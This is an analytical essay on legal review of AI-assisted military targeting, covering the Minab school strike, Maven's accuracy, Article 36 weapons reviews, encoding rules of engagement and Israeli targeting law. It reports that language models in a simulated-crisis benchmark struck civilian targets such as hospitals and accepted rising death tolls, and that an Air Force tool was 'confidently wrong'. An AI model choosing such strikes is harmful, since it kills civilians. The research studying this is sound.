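On 13 March Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command. Just Security's article on the inquiry explains that such investigations are administrative and that investigators should refer any evidence of a crime to military criminal investigators. It says the investigators should establish why any error in verifying the target occurred and when, if ever, someone assessed whether the strike complied with the duty to take precautions. The answers could show what part the lawyers played.

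The Pentagon has been slow to share what it has learned about the Iran school strike. In July The Jerusalem Post relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed an intelligence review of the strike (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Investigators had interviewed service members involved, but the Pentagon had released no results. Lawmakers demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). On 13 October Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth for a release date by 26 October. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections. As of 23 October the Pentagon had announced no date.

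Outsiders have had to judge the strike on public evidence. *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026), published on 17 November, is one such legal assessment. *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries over US attack* (Press TV, 2026), from Iranian state media, reported on 22 November that Iran's government had submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries.

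### Software and old records

Software could have caught the error at Minab. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automated check against public services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to examine. Such a check would probably have flagged the school, because it was in public mapping data. A program that linked the intelligence tools to the target database might also have alerted an analyst to the 2019 note.

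Checking a target list against public maps needs little staff time. If software compared 1,000 targets with the maps and flagged 50, analysts could spend half an hour on each flagged target and finish in 25 hours, compared with 500 hours for the whole list. Five analysts could review the flagged targets in five hours, well within the preparation time for a first-day list. The lawyer could then concentrate on the targets where the records disagreed.

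Public maps, like the no-strike list, can be out of date, and an enemy could add a false school to a map to protect a base. A flag should therefore prompt someone to check the site, without automatically removing it from the target list. Someone also needs the authority and time to act on the flag. The analyst's warning was correct but had no effect because it never left the tool in which the analyst wrote it.

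A targeting system can carry an old classification error from a database into a ranked target list within minutes. The lawyer then sees a recommendation produced that morning, although the classification behind it may be more than ten years old. Just Security's analysis warns that a system such as Maven could give an inherited error "a false aura of analytical confidence". To prevent that, the software would have to show the date and source of the original classification beside the new recommendation.

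Companies and officials now present AI as a way to protect civilians. The Pentagon announced an initiative on AI agents after the Los Angeles Times report, and TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes the company's new emphasis on civilian protection. Early evidence offers little support for the idea. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for the monitoring group Airwars, examines early American experiments with military AI in Somalia. It found that civilian harm increased when the United States introduced the technology, and found no evidence that the technology reduced harm. The increase does not prove that the software caused the harm. The tools were also much older than those in use in 2026, and they may not have been designed to find stale records, which is a simpler task than finding targets.

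## Can a lawyer rely on earlier testing of the tool?

A lawyer can learn within minutes when someone last checked a database entry, if an analyst is free to look it up. Testing the software that turned the entry into a recommendation would take far longer, and would need engineers, access to the system and hundreds of examples whose correct classification is already known. A lawyer reviewing one target has to rely on earlier testing by other people.

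Lawyers routinely rely on earlier testing of weapons, such as specialists' figures for how far a bomb throws fragments. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, argue that commanders may treat AI in much the same way, relying on the people who developed, tested and reviewed a system. But commanders need real grounds for believing that the system works as the law requires. Sari and Evans write that launching a strike on its recommendation without such grounds is "no better than flipping a coin". The alternative to relying on earlier testing is for staff to reassess the intelligence by hand, which slows targeting to human speed and removes much of the reason for having the tool.

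Sari and Evans apply this to a case from a set of playing cards on AI ethics that a British defence laboratory helped to develop. A commander orders an urgent strike on an AI system's recommendation, but the system's information about civilian movements is flawed and the strike causes excessive civilian harm. The commentary on the card raises the question of whether the commander or the developers were responsible. Sari and Evans argue that a commander who had no assurance about the system, did not understand its reasons and ignored other available information clearly broke the law of war.

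### What "validated" can mean

A staff officer might tell the lawyer that the military has validated the tool that nominated the metal workshop. The officer could mean that engineers tested the tool, that lawyers reviewed it as a weapon, that officials authorised its use, or only that the vendor vouched for it.

Engineers test a tool by running it on examples whose answers they know and counting the mistakes. According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), they struggle to use formal methods to prove mathematically how an AI system will behave, and depend instead on simulations and trials, which give a partial picture. Buchan's *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026) adds that without a technical explanation, a good record of telling fighters from civilians may be "more luck than judgement".

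Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a legal review, known as a weapons review, of any new weapon, means or method of warfare. Reviewers ask whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. They must understand the test results, but Buchan notes that Article 36 does not require them to assess how efficient the weapon is. A tool could pass despite making many mistakes if the reviewers thought that people could use it lawfully.

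Officials may authorise software for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, signed a memo that made Maven an official programme of record and pushed every service to adopt it by September, according to Livingstone's article in Air Force Times. The memo is not evidence of how often Maven identifies workshops correctly.

A seller's assurances are the weakest basis for relying on a tool. Buchan quotes the ICRC's guidance that a state buying a weapon must conduct its own review and cannot simply rely on the manufacturer's view of its legality, or on another state's. The buyer may also use the product in ways the seller never considered. Sari and Evans point out that no international rule obliges companies to design only systems that armies can use lawfully, and that private investors now fund much of the development.

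### Does a targeting tool need a weapons review?

Article 36 covers any new "weapon, means or method of warfare", but the treaty does not define these terms, so lawyers disagree about whether the article applies to software that only recommends targets.

Buchan defines a means of warfare as equipment that is not itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force. He thinks Habsora, Lavender and Where's Daddy?, a companion system that tracks suspects to their homes, meet this definition because they help people to identify what or whom to attack. States must therefore review them, in his view, even though people make the final decision. He would exempt software that maps terrain or helps a pilot to navigate. A post on the ICRC's blog (2022) goes further and proposes reviewing "technologies of warfare", on the ground that the choice of unarmed technology may affect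 what a military can do as much as the choice of weapons.

Sari and Evans use narrower definitions. They count as means only weapons and whatever a weapon needs to work as intended, and as methods only the ways a force delivers attacks, such as aerial bombardment. Under these definitions, a program that informs a commander's decision is neither, just as a computer used to prepare slides for a targeting board is neither. However, they think the program could count as a method if other forces struck the targets it nominated with no decision in between. They make this argument about the duty in Article 57 to choose means and methods of attack that spare civilians, but if the words have the same sense in Article 36, most decision-support systems need no weapons review.

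Both positions have trouble with borderline cases. Buchan's definition could include a shared spreadsheet of targets, since staff also use that to process targeting information. Sari and Evans's exception depends on what counts as a decision, and the officer who spent 20 seconds on each Lavender target decided very little. Sari and Evans accept that the line between supporting and replacing human judgment is "at best fluid".

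On either view, someone has to establish that the tool is reliable enough for lawful use, so the dispute matters less than it might seem. In a weapons review, the state does this before the tool reaches a headquarters, when engineers and specialist lawyers have time. Without a review, the commander may have to do it during a campaign. Buchan says that commanders and their legal advisers can carry out reviews themselves, but he doubts that they would always have the technical knowledge to review AI or access to experts who have it.

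### What the United States, Britain and Israel do

By a 2019 estimate that Buchan cites, fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct weapons reviews at all.

The United States conducts legal reviews of new weapons as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I reflects customary law. Its policy covers weapons and weapon systems but not other means of warfare, so a program that ranks targets would need a review only if it counted as part of a weapon system.

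The Pentagon's main rules on testing autonomy are in *DOD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which sets testing requirements and requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons. The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, so it is unclear whether it applies to software like Maven, whose recommendations other forces carry out. A Pentagon spokesperson refused to discuss how the review process applied to any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that connects finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right, which would require changing the current definition.

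On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, the order aimed to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked what would reduce the risks if the revision "compresses test, evaluation, verification, and validation". The 90 days ended on 3 September, and no new version appears to be public.

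A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes provisions in the annual defence bill that would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and have the Pentagon share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. The rules concern fully autonomous weapons, so they may be of little help to a lawyer reviewing a Maven nomination. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has halved the staff of the office that oversees much of its operational testing, according to the Brennan Center.

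Article 36 binds Britain. Its Ministry of Defence stated in 2016 that it reviews a system again after any change in its use or capability, and that it does its own review of equipment that another state's forces already use. The ministry's guidance on AI covers law in much less detail. Sari and Evans count almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law in the relevant section of the main document, JSP 936. They also found no mention of law in its passages on assurance, the work of establishing that a system performs as it should. They want the ministry to settle what the law requires of AI and to tell companies early. Britain is already buying. In September 2025 it agreed a partnership with Palantir that could be worth £750 million.

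In 2016 an Israeli diplomat called legal reviews the best way for a state to ensure that it uses only lawful means of warfare, but did not accept a duty to conduct them. Articles of War's *Beyond The Headlines* (2024), a commentary on the Israeli systems, discusses Habsora as an example of "nonweaponized" AI. If the Israeli military sees Habsora the same way, it may have concluded that no review was necessary. States usually keep their reviews secret, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it conducted one.

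### The published accuracy figures

The best-known figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. In Livingstone's summary, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The Brennan Center describes what seem to be the same results more narrowly, as about 60 per cent for a tank in good weather and 30 per cent in snow. If the Brennan Center is right, Maven's average for all objects in all weather was probably lower than 60 per cent.

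Neither summary defines the 60 per cent figure. It could be the share of real tanks that Maven found, or the share of its labels that were correct. A lawyer needs to know the share of correct labels, because a file arrives only after the tool has labelled something.

The experimental Air Force tool of 2021 was about 25 per cent accurate but 90 per cent confident in its results. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the Air Force for giving it the wrong training data.

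These results are old, and Maven has changed a great deal since 2024. Its image recognition may now be much better, so a lawyer should not quote 60 per cent as Maven's accuracy today, either to attack a nomination or to defend it. The figures are still useful evidence that the same software can be twice as accurate in one set of conditions as in another.

### From an average to one target

A tool's average test result is a poor guide to a particular target if the tool was tested somewhere else. Human Rights Watch warns that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a tool meant for another. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Livingstone that automatic targeting catches fewer than half the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. He thought it effective in large offensives against unhidden targets, which may describe Iran's fixed bases. The same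 tool could therefore perform better against Iranian bases than in Ukraine, so a test in either place could be misleading about the other. An enemy can also try to fool the software. Buchan gives the example of altering a school bus so that a system mistakes it for a military vehicle.

An average can hide poor results on rare types of target. Suppose engineers test a tool on 1,980 pictures of vehicles and 20 of workshops. It gets 1,881 of the vehicles right, or 95 per cent, but only eight of the workshops, or 40 per cent. The test report would give an overall accuracy of 94 per cent.

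A software update can also make a test result obsolete. If the Pentagon's contractors replace Claude in Maven with another company's model, earlier tests of Claude will be of little use in judging the replacement. Buchan thinks Article 36 requires a new review after a material change to a system, but not continuous review. Australia, however, plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service. The Department of Defense requires a new senior review of an autonomous weapon if its algorithms, missions, operating environments or targets change substantially. Performance can decline without any update, because the enemy and the battlefield change. Sari and Evans therefore expect the people who operate a system to keep monitoring it.

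Staff may also change how they use the tool. Engineers might test a program assuming that an analyst will spend an hour on each suggestion. A headquarters short of targets might then allow only a few seconds, or lower the score needed to put a name on the list. Testing the software does not reveal errors in the records that staff feed into it. Excellent test results for Maven's image recognition would not have corrected the database entry for the school at Minab.

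### When real targets are rare

Even a test of the right version on the right kind of building can mislead, because the test may include a much higher proportion of real targets than the tool's search area does in use. Suppose a tool searches satellite images for workshops that make rocket parts. It flags 90 per cent of the real ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other buildings. In the table, only the mix of buildings changes.

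| Where the tool is used | Rocket workshops | Other buildings | Workshops flagged | Other buildings flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test, half of it workshops | 500 | 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| Industrial district | 50 | 200 | 45 | 10 | 82% |
| Area around known launch sites | 50 | 1,000 | 45 | 50 | 47% |
| Whole city | 50 | 10,000 | 45 | 500 | 8% |

The tool has the same error rates in every row. In the city, about 92 per cent of the buildings it flags are not workshops, because it flags 45 of the 50 workshops but also 500 of the 10,000 ordinary buildings. Its makers could still truthfully claim 95 per cent accuracy there, since it classifies 9,545 of the 10,050 buildings correctly. A program that never flagged anything would be 99.5 per cent accurate. If engineers cut the false flags from 5 per cent of ordinary buildings to 1 per cent, more than two-thirds of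 the flags in the city would still be wrong.

Analysts would remove many of the false flags before the files reached the lawyer. If they caught nine in ten and kept every real workshop, the lawyer would receive 95 files, 50 of them on ordinary buildings. A lawyer told only that the tool was 95 per cent accurate and that analysts caught nine in ten mistakes might expect one file in 200 to be wrong.

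The lawyer can get a rough idea of this problem by asking how many buildings the software searched and how many it flagged. If it flagged 545 buildings in a city where intelligence staff believe there are about 50 workshops, at least nine in ten of the flags must be wrong. If staff had good independent reasons to search only the industrial district, a flag there would be much more likely to be correct.

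### What the lawyer would need to see

To rely on earlier testing responsibly, a legal adviser would need a short document for each tool, in terms that a non-engineer could follow, covering at least these points:

- who tested the tool, where and when, on which kinds of target, and whether the testers were independent of the seller;
- what share of its flags were wrong for each kind of target, at the score threshold now in use and with a realistic mix of real targets and ordinary objects;
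- which version the testers used, which version is running now, and what has changed;
- what uses the legal reviewers approved, and on what conditions;
- how often analysts have rejected the tool's suggestions in the current campaign, and what later evidence showed about the ones they accepted.

Weapons reviews already offer a model for specifying the conditions of use. Buchan imagines an armed robot vehicle that distinguishes fighters from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but badly at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer could give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which they may use the vehicle. Australia's guide lets reviewers approve a weapon as generally lawful subject to "employment considerations". At a 2023 meeting on autonomous weapons, several experts said that legal advisers need to know the conditions that reviewers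 considered, partly so that they can tell when a new use calls for another review.

There is no clear public evidence that any military gives its legal advisers such a document for a decision-support system. Some militaries may do so in secret, and others may be unable to because a company can treat its algorithms as proprietary. The Brennan Center says this makes it hard for the military to inspect them for bias.

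An adviser without the document would have to judge the workshop only on what the analysts had found themselves, so the adviser would need to ask how long they had spent on the file.

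## Can legal checks be written into software?

Software could do some of the legal adviser's checking. A program can measure the distance from a target to the nearest listed hospital much faster than a lawyer can, but there is no agreed way to calculate whether four civilian deaths would be excessive. Most proposals for legal software fall between these two tasks, and they are less convincing the more the task depends on judgement.

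### Looking up protected places

The simplest check compares a target's coordinates with the no-strike list and warns staff if a protected site is at the same place. A radius search, like Palantir's collateral concern check, finds every listed site within a set distance of the target. Commanders can require several checks during the targeting process, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A later check can catch a site added to the list after the first check. Palantir's AI tools also search other data for signs of civilians, which staff can confirm or reject.

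The search radius strongly affects how many protected sites staff must consider. Suppose a city has 20 protected places per square kilometre, spread evenly. Across 1,000 targets, a search within 100 metres of each would return about 630 sites, and a search within 500 metres would return about 15,700. Busy staff therefore have a reason to reduce the radius.

The list may also record a large hospital as a single point. If that point is the main gate, 120 metres from the workshop, a 100-metre search will miss the hospital even if one of its wards backs on to the workshop. Engineers can fix this by storing the outline of each site.

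A match found by the program does not make the strike unlawful, but the lawyer must then assess what the weapon would do to the hospital. This division of work suits software well because the program only has to take measurements.

### One rule written as conditions

Rules of engagement look easier to turn into code than the law, because they are already orders that set conditions. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (2024) published a proposal to use rules of engagement as the framework for regulating military AI, partly because they are concrete but flexible.

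Suppose a commander issues this rule: "A colonel may approve a strike on a workshop that makes rocket parts if an analyst has confirmed production in the past seven days, no site on the no-strike list is within 200 metres, staff expect no more than five civilian deaths, the unit has taken all feasible precautions, and the expected civilian harm is not excessive." A programmer would split the rule up as follows.

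| Condition | What the program can check | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| A colonel approves | The rank attached to the user's account | Whether the colonel read the file |
| An analyst confirmed production within seven days | The date of the last confirmation | Whether the analyst was right |
| No listed site within 200 metres | The result of a radius search | Whether the list is complete |
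| No more than five expected civilian deaths | The number in the estimate | Whether the estimate is sound |
| The unit has taken all feasible precautions | Whether someone ticked a box | Whether anything more was feasible |
| The expected harm is not excessive | Whether someone ticked a box | Whether the harm is excessive |

The first four conditions translate well into software, provided that people enter accurate facts. Software can also handle doubt to some extent. If nobody has entered a confirmation date, the program can block the strike, much as the law requires an attacker in doubt to treat a person as a civilian.

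"Feasible" is hard to write into software because it depends on what else the commander could do at the time. A programmer might replace it with a checklist that requires an image less than 24 hours old. That is too lenient on a quiet day, when an idle drone over the city could easily take a new image. If rockets are falling on a town and every drone is busy, a two-day-old image might be the best available, but the checklist would reject it. The programmer could add conditions for idle drones and incoming rockets, but would then need others for cloud cover, fuel and the needs of other units.

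"Excessive" is even harder to write into software, because applying it means comparing civilian deaths with military advantage, and the two have no common unit. The limit of five deaths does not solve this, because it only determines who may approve the strike.

The safest design would let the program stop a strike but never approve one. That could still save lawyers a lot of time. If the program sent back 300 of a day's 1,000 nominations for old confirmations or missing signatures, ten lawyers on duty around the clock would have about 20 minutes for each remaining nomination, up from 14.

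Several recent designs put encoded legal rules inside autonomous machines. In one, described in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) by Blycha, Myint and colleagues, a planner writes an ordinary mission plan and pairs its paragraphs with coded clauses. Each clause states a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice it requires. A legal officer reviews the clauses, and staff load them into the machine before launch. The program then checks each act against the clauses and can allow it, refuse it or refer it to an officer. If the machine loses contact, it is authorized to act only within the area and time limits the commander set in advance.

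Blycha and colleagues' worked example is an imaginary search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, whose program blocks manoeuvres outside its clauses. Checking a manoeuvre this way is much easier than deciding whether to bomb a workshop. They leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper and list empirical validation among their open questions. They also want the program to reject intelligence whose origin or integrity it cannot verify. This would catch a forged or altered record, but the database entry for the school at Minab would probably have passed, because it was a genuine official record that was wrong.

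Lincoln's *Architecture Series* (2026), a draft that a team submitted to a US Army hackathon, takes a similar approach. It treats the commander's signed rules as source code, compiles them into a program and logs which paragraph led to each decision. As a competition entry, it is evidence of interest in the idea but does not establish that it works. The armed forces and their suppliers are also interested. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026) examines how American software companies approach law-of-war requirements in autonomous combat systems, and reports that the US Air Force validated a reference architecture for autonomy software in February 2026.

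### Recognising who may not be attacked

In 2009, well before Maven, the American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a program that would sit between an armed robot's control software and its weapons. It would check each proposed attack against prohibitions drawn from the law of war, and would let the robot fire only if none applied and its orders called for the attack. It would then compare weapons and firing positions to find an option that kept civilian harm within what the target's military importance could justify.

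Arkin and his colleagues demonstrated the governor in simulation. Its prohibitions work like the conditions in the table above, but they depend on the robot recognising what it sees. The calculation of civilian harm also depends on the values that people assign to the target and to the harm they will accept, so those people make most of the proportionality judgement in advance.

*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes Athena AI, an Australian system that searches images for non-combatants, protected symbols, and signs of surrender or injury. When it finds one, it alerts the operator that the person or object cannot be targeted. The developers began with difficult scenarios written by a former military legal officer, then held workshops with lawyers, philosophers and other specialists. The workshops produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework,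 which the team reviews every six months.

Because Athena AI only warns against attacks, its mistakes are less dangerous than those of a tool that nominates targets. A false warning may let a fighter escape, while a missing warning leaves the operator no worse off than without the software. This is true only if operators keep checking for themselves. If they come to treat the absence of a warning as permission, they could kill someone whose white flag the software missed.

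The legal categories are also harder to recognise than the list suggests. Injured fighters are protected only if they have stopped fighting, so detecting a wound is not enough to establish that someone is protected. Roberson and colleagues, one of whom worked for the company that makes Athena AI, report no test results, though they say independent evaluation was part of the plan.

Machines have a longer record of selecting plainly military targets than ambiguous ones. Sari (2026) points out that automatic defences such as the US Navy's Phalanx gun have so far mainly engaged targets like missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians. It is harder to tell whether a workshop is a military target, because one that makes rocket parts looks much the same as one that makes garden gates.

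### Experts disagree about proportionality

Software that judged proportionality would need correct answers to learn from, or at least to be tested against. In *Unreliable protection*, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020) examined whether experts could supply them. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the participants were 289 academics in law and ethics from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli military officers, and 960 American citizens. Each read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much civilian harm would be legitimate.

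The researchers looked at whether people's answers responded to relevant factors, whether they resisted bias, and whether the experts agreed with one another. Unlike the citizens, the academics and officers responded well to relevant factors and understood the principle in the abstract. But neither group of experts reached reasonable agreement. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers did. *In Bello Proportionality*, a later paper by three of the researchers, argues that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance.

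The experiment used short scenarios, whereas a real commander would have staff, a legal adviser and far more information. Discussion might bring people's judgments closer together, or it might only move them toward the view of the most senior person in the room. The experiment also concerned how many civilian deaths are acceptable in attacks on legitimate targets, so it is not evidence that experts disagree about bombing a hospital full of patients.

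The disagreement is a serious problem for a programmer, who has to choose a way to combine the experts' answers. Suppose ten experts say that the most civilian deaths they would accept in a strike on the workshop are 0, 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 and 50. If staff expect eight deaths, five experts would call the strike excessive and five would not. A program that uses the average of their answers, 14, would allow the strike, but one that uses the median, 7.5, would refuse it. The law of war does not say which formula is right.

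The same disagreement can support an argument for software. If lawyers differ this much, whether a target's neighbors are killed may depend on which lawyer is on duty, whereas a program would treat identical cases alike. That consistency has value, but a program that was too permissive would be too permissive in every strike. A better use might be to show the lawyer how commanders decided similar cases. If a proposed strike would kill far more civilians than any earlier one of its kind, the lawyer could then ask why.

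Amichai Cohen, who directs a security programme at the Israel Democracy Institute, drew a different conclusion from the experiment. He thinks applying proportionality should focus on the process before an attack and the investigation of civilian harm afterwards. Software can help with both by recording when someone estimated the harm, which alternatives the staff considered and what they later learned about the dead.

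### Language models as drafters and critics

Language models can work with words like "excessive" without turning them into numbers. Staff would give the model the target package, the rules of engagement and the relevant law, and it would draft an opinion applying the rules to the facts. Maven's language model may already do something like this, though the evidence is thin.

The draft would take its facts from the file, so it would repeat any errors in it. It could also influence a lawyer who had not yet formed a view, much as the robot swayed the less confident participants in the Holbrook experiment.

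Using the model as a critic avoids some of this. The lawyer could write a preliminary opinion and then use the model to find weaknesses in it. In the workshop file, a model might flag that the phone report and the summary of night-time activity cover the same nine dates, which the lawyer could check in a minute. A mistaken objection would waste a little time, which is far less serious than a mistaken approval that could kill the neighbours. The lawyer would still have to remember that the model may have missed something when it finds no weaknesses.

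Published tests give only indirect evidence of how well models would do this work. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises, 30 with each of three models. In each crisis, one model controlled six imaginary countries for 14 turns. On each turn, a country could choose three of 30 actions, ranging from diplomatic messages to air strikes. Fifteen of the actions were strikes, five each on military targets, "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power plants, and civilian targets such as a refugee camp and a hospital.

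| Model | Crises with a strike on a civilian target | Civilian-target strikes per crisis | Dual-use strikes per crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

If every country used all three choices, each crisis involved 252 choices, and picking at random would have produced 42 strikes on civilian targets. The models chose civilian targets far less often than chance would predict, but did not avoid them reliably enough to be trusted with the decision. The number of dual-use strikes did not differ significantly between models, and such strikes may be lawful.

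The models also accepted more harm as each crisis went on. Drinkall used past attacks to estimate a death toll for each dual-use and civilian target, and the average estimate per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A legal tool that drifted in a similar way might give laxer opinions late in a long campaign than at the start.

The benchmark has limits, most of which Drinkall acknowledges. Half the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and the death tolls are rough estimates. The models are also well behind those of late 2026. More importantly for legal review, the models played governments rather than legal advisers. A model needs no legal analysis to recognise that "civilian hospital" is a bad choice from a menu, so the results measure what the models were willing to do, not how well they could review a target package.

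Drinkall also describes a 2025 benchmark by Mavi and colleagues that measured how often models refused unlawful targeting orders. Drinkall thinks refusing flagrant violations may not be enough, because many real decisions are legally unclear. A test for an adviser's tool would also need lawful orders, since a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

Drinkall had no human participants to compare with the models, and the Statman experiment cannot provide that comparison because it used a different task. The human standard is clear for deliberate attacks on civilians. Statman told the Israel Democracy Institute that when armies do this, "everyone knows that's murder." But people disagree so much about proportionality that nobody could mark a model's answers right or wrong.

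In a more useful test, researchers would plant known faults in old target packages, such as an outdated classification, two reports that share one source, or a school missing from the map. Some lawyers would review the packages alone and others with a language model, and the researchers would count the faults each group found and the fault-free packages each wrongly rejected. Including fault-free packages would show whether the model helped lawyers notice problems or only made them more suspicious.

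### Does machine-speed war need machine-speed lawyers?

In about 2019, Walter Coppersmith, a US Air Force reserve lawyer who also ran a software company, argued in *Autonomous Weapons Need Autonomous Lawyers* that human advisers would struggle to keep up with weapons that decide in milliseconds, and that defences against cyberattacks already act before a commander can review them. He proposed training a legal AI on the records of air operations over Iraq and Syria, including their results and the rules of engagement in force at the time. Those operations averaged more than 20,000 combat sorties a year from 2015 to 2017. The AI would learn how the rules applied to past missions and extend them to new ones, while human lawyers checked and refined it.

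Coppersmith supported his prediction with the example of AlphaGo, the Google program that became better than the best human players of the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself. Every game of Go has a winner, so the program could learn which moves worked. The main weakness of the plan is that combat records show what the crew attacked and under which rules, but usually include no agreed verdict on whether the attack was proportionate. If staff mistook a house for a barracks and never found out, the AI would learn from the strike as if it had been a lawful attack on a barracks.

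Other critics object to turning legal judgement into computation. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that decision-support software may reduce proportionality to arithmetic and push aside the reasoning and ethical deliberation that the law requires. She sees the casualty cut-off value as an early step in that direction. A commander could end up making an unlawful decision that the software's output appeared to justify. Machine learning adds a further difficulty because it assesses a new attack by its resemblance to past ones, while the law requires an assessment of the new attack's own circumstances.

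Dorsey accepts that such tools can sometimes help to prevent violations, and her objection has little force against a program that measures distances or compares dates. The objection also assumes that human reviewers really deliberate, but a lawyer with 36 seconds for a file does not deliberate much and might do better if software had already checked the coordinates and dates.

The argument that legal checks must be automated to keep up with the speed of combat is strongest when the enemy sets the pace. Nobody can consult a lawyer while a missile is seconds from a ship, so lawyers have to approve the defensive system's settings in advance. The argument is much weaker when the commander has chosen to hurry, because that choice creates the need for automation. Human Rights Watch argues that choosing to hurry does not excuse poor precautions.

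People can also misuse a sound program. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* points out that systems such as Lavender could in principle pass a formal legal review and still contribute to unlawful attacks because of how people use them. If the code sets a limit of five deaths and an officer's staff expect six, the officer has a reason to ask them for a new estimate. If the program keeps both estimates and the lawyer can see them, the officer would at least have to explain the change.

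Coppersmith argues that a legal AI could apply a change in the rules of engagement across a war zone at once. It would apply a mistake just as quickly. If someone entered a search distance of 20 metres instead of the 200 in the order, every unit would have the wrong rule within minutes, and most targets would pass the check without anyone noticing the error. Before each release, lawyers and programmers could run the new version on several hundred old targets and review every result that changed.

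## How does legal approval work in the Israeli military?

In the Israeli military, people still do the legal checks, and on paper their opinions carry more weight than an American judge advocate's advice. The Military Advocate General, a major general outside the operational chain of command, heads the military's legal service. The defence minister appoints this officer on the recommendation of the chief of staff, the military's top commander. However, the Israeli government says that the Military Advocate General answers only to the law on legal questions and that the service's opinions bind commanders.

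If a lawyer finds a strike unlawful, an Israeli commander must, in theory, drop it or persuade a more senior lawyer to change the opinion. An American commander can reject such an opinion at their own legal risk. An opinion that a strike is lawful does not oblige anyone to carry it out.

### The lawyers and their posts

In *'International defenders'*, an article from the early weeks of the Gaza war that began in October 2023, Zimuki reported that advisers in the field get their authority from the Military Advocate General and consult that officer when necessary. She reported that the civilian attorney general and her deputies also joined discussions of operations.

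The Military Advocate General also oversees the military's prosecutors and decides whether to open a criminal investigation when a strike kills people it should not have killed. Lawyers from the same service may have approved that strike.

The military's legal service has several hundred lawyers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF legal chief set to decide on high-profile Gaza war crimes cases*. Its International Law Department advises on targets. In wartime, other specialists in the law of war, both regular and reserve officers, join the department's lawyers in the Operational Law Apparatus, which the head of the department commands, according to *Inside IDF Targeting* (Articles of War, 2023) by John Merriam, a US Army lawyer who has studied the department.

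Merriam wrote that the military has legal advice at "every echelon of command". But in its account of the Gaza war, The Jerusalem Post places lawyers no lower than division headquarters. Officers below that level presumably had to contact a lawyer elsewhere.

### Reviewing a planned target

If the metal workshop suspected of making rocket parts were in Gaza and planners had months to study it, intelligence staff would propose it as a target and a lawyer from the International Law Department would review the proposal. Merriam says the department's lawyers decide whether each proposed target qualifies as a military objective, raise any concerns about proportionality and point out other legal restrictions, but do not choose the targets.

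Legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers then revise the proposals together in what Israeli writers call the target room. An engineer could presumably say which walls next to the workshop a given bomb would bring down. A commander makes the final decision and should also look at the intercepts and the dates of the images behind the proposal. An approved target can go into the "target bank", a database of people and places that the military has researched in advance.

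Merriam reports that Israel accepts most of Additional Protocol I's targeting rules as customary law. These include the presumption that a person is a civilian when there is doubt, which the military applies by asking what is reasonable in the circumstances.

Israel's rules on who may be attacked are more permissive than the ICRC's. The ICRC holds that an attacker may strike a member of an armed group at any time only if that person's continuing role is to fight. Israel and the United States reject this restriction, so an Israeli lawyer would treat a cook in Hamas's armed wing as a lawful target even when he is asleep at home, subject to proportionality and precautions. The lawyer therefore mainly has to decide whether a person is a member, which a database like Lavender is also supposed to help establish.

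Officials told Zimuki that planned killings of named people were a difficult dilemma. The lawyers weigh the target's seniority, what he is planning and the likelihood of another chance to kill him against the harm to people near him. The officials said the military had called back aircraft already on their way to bomb because it became clear that many bystanders would die.

People other than lawyers could also stop a strike. According to The Jerusalem Post, intelligence officers responsible for Israeli hostages in Gaza often disrupted legally permitted plans because hostages might be nearby.

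### The police ceremony of 2008

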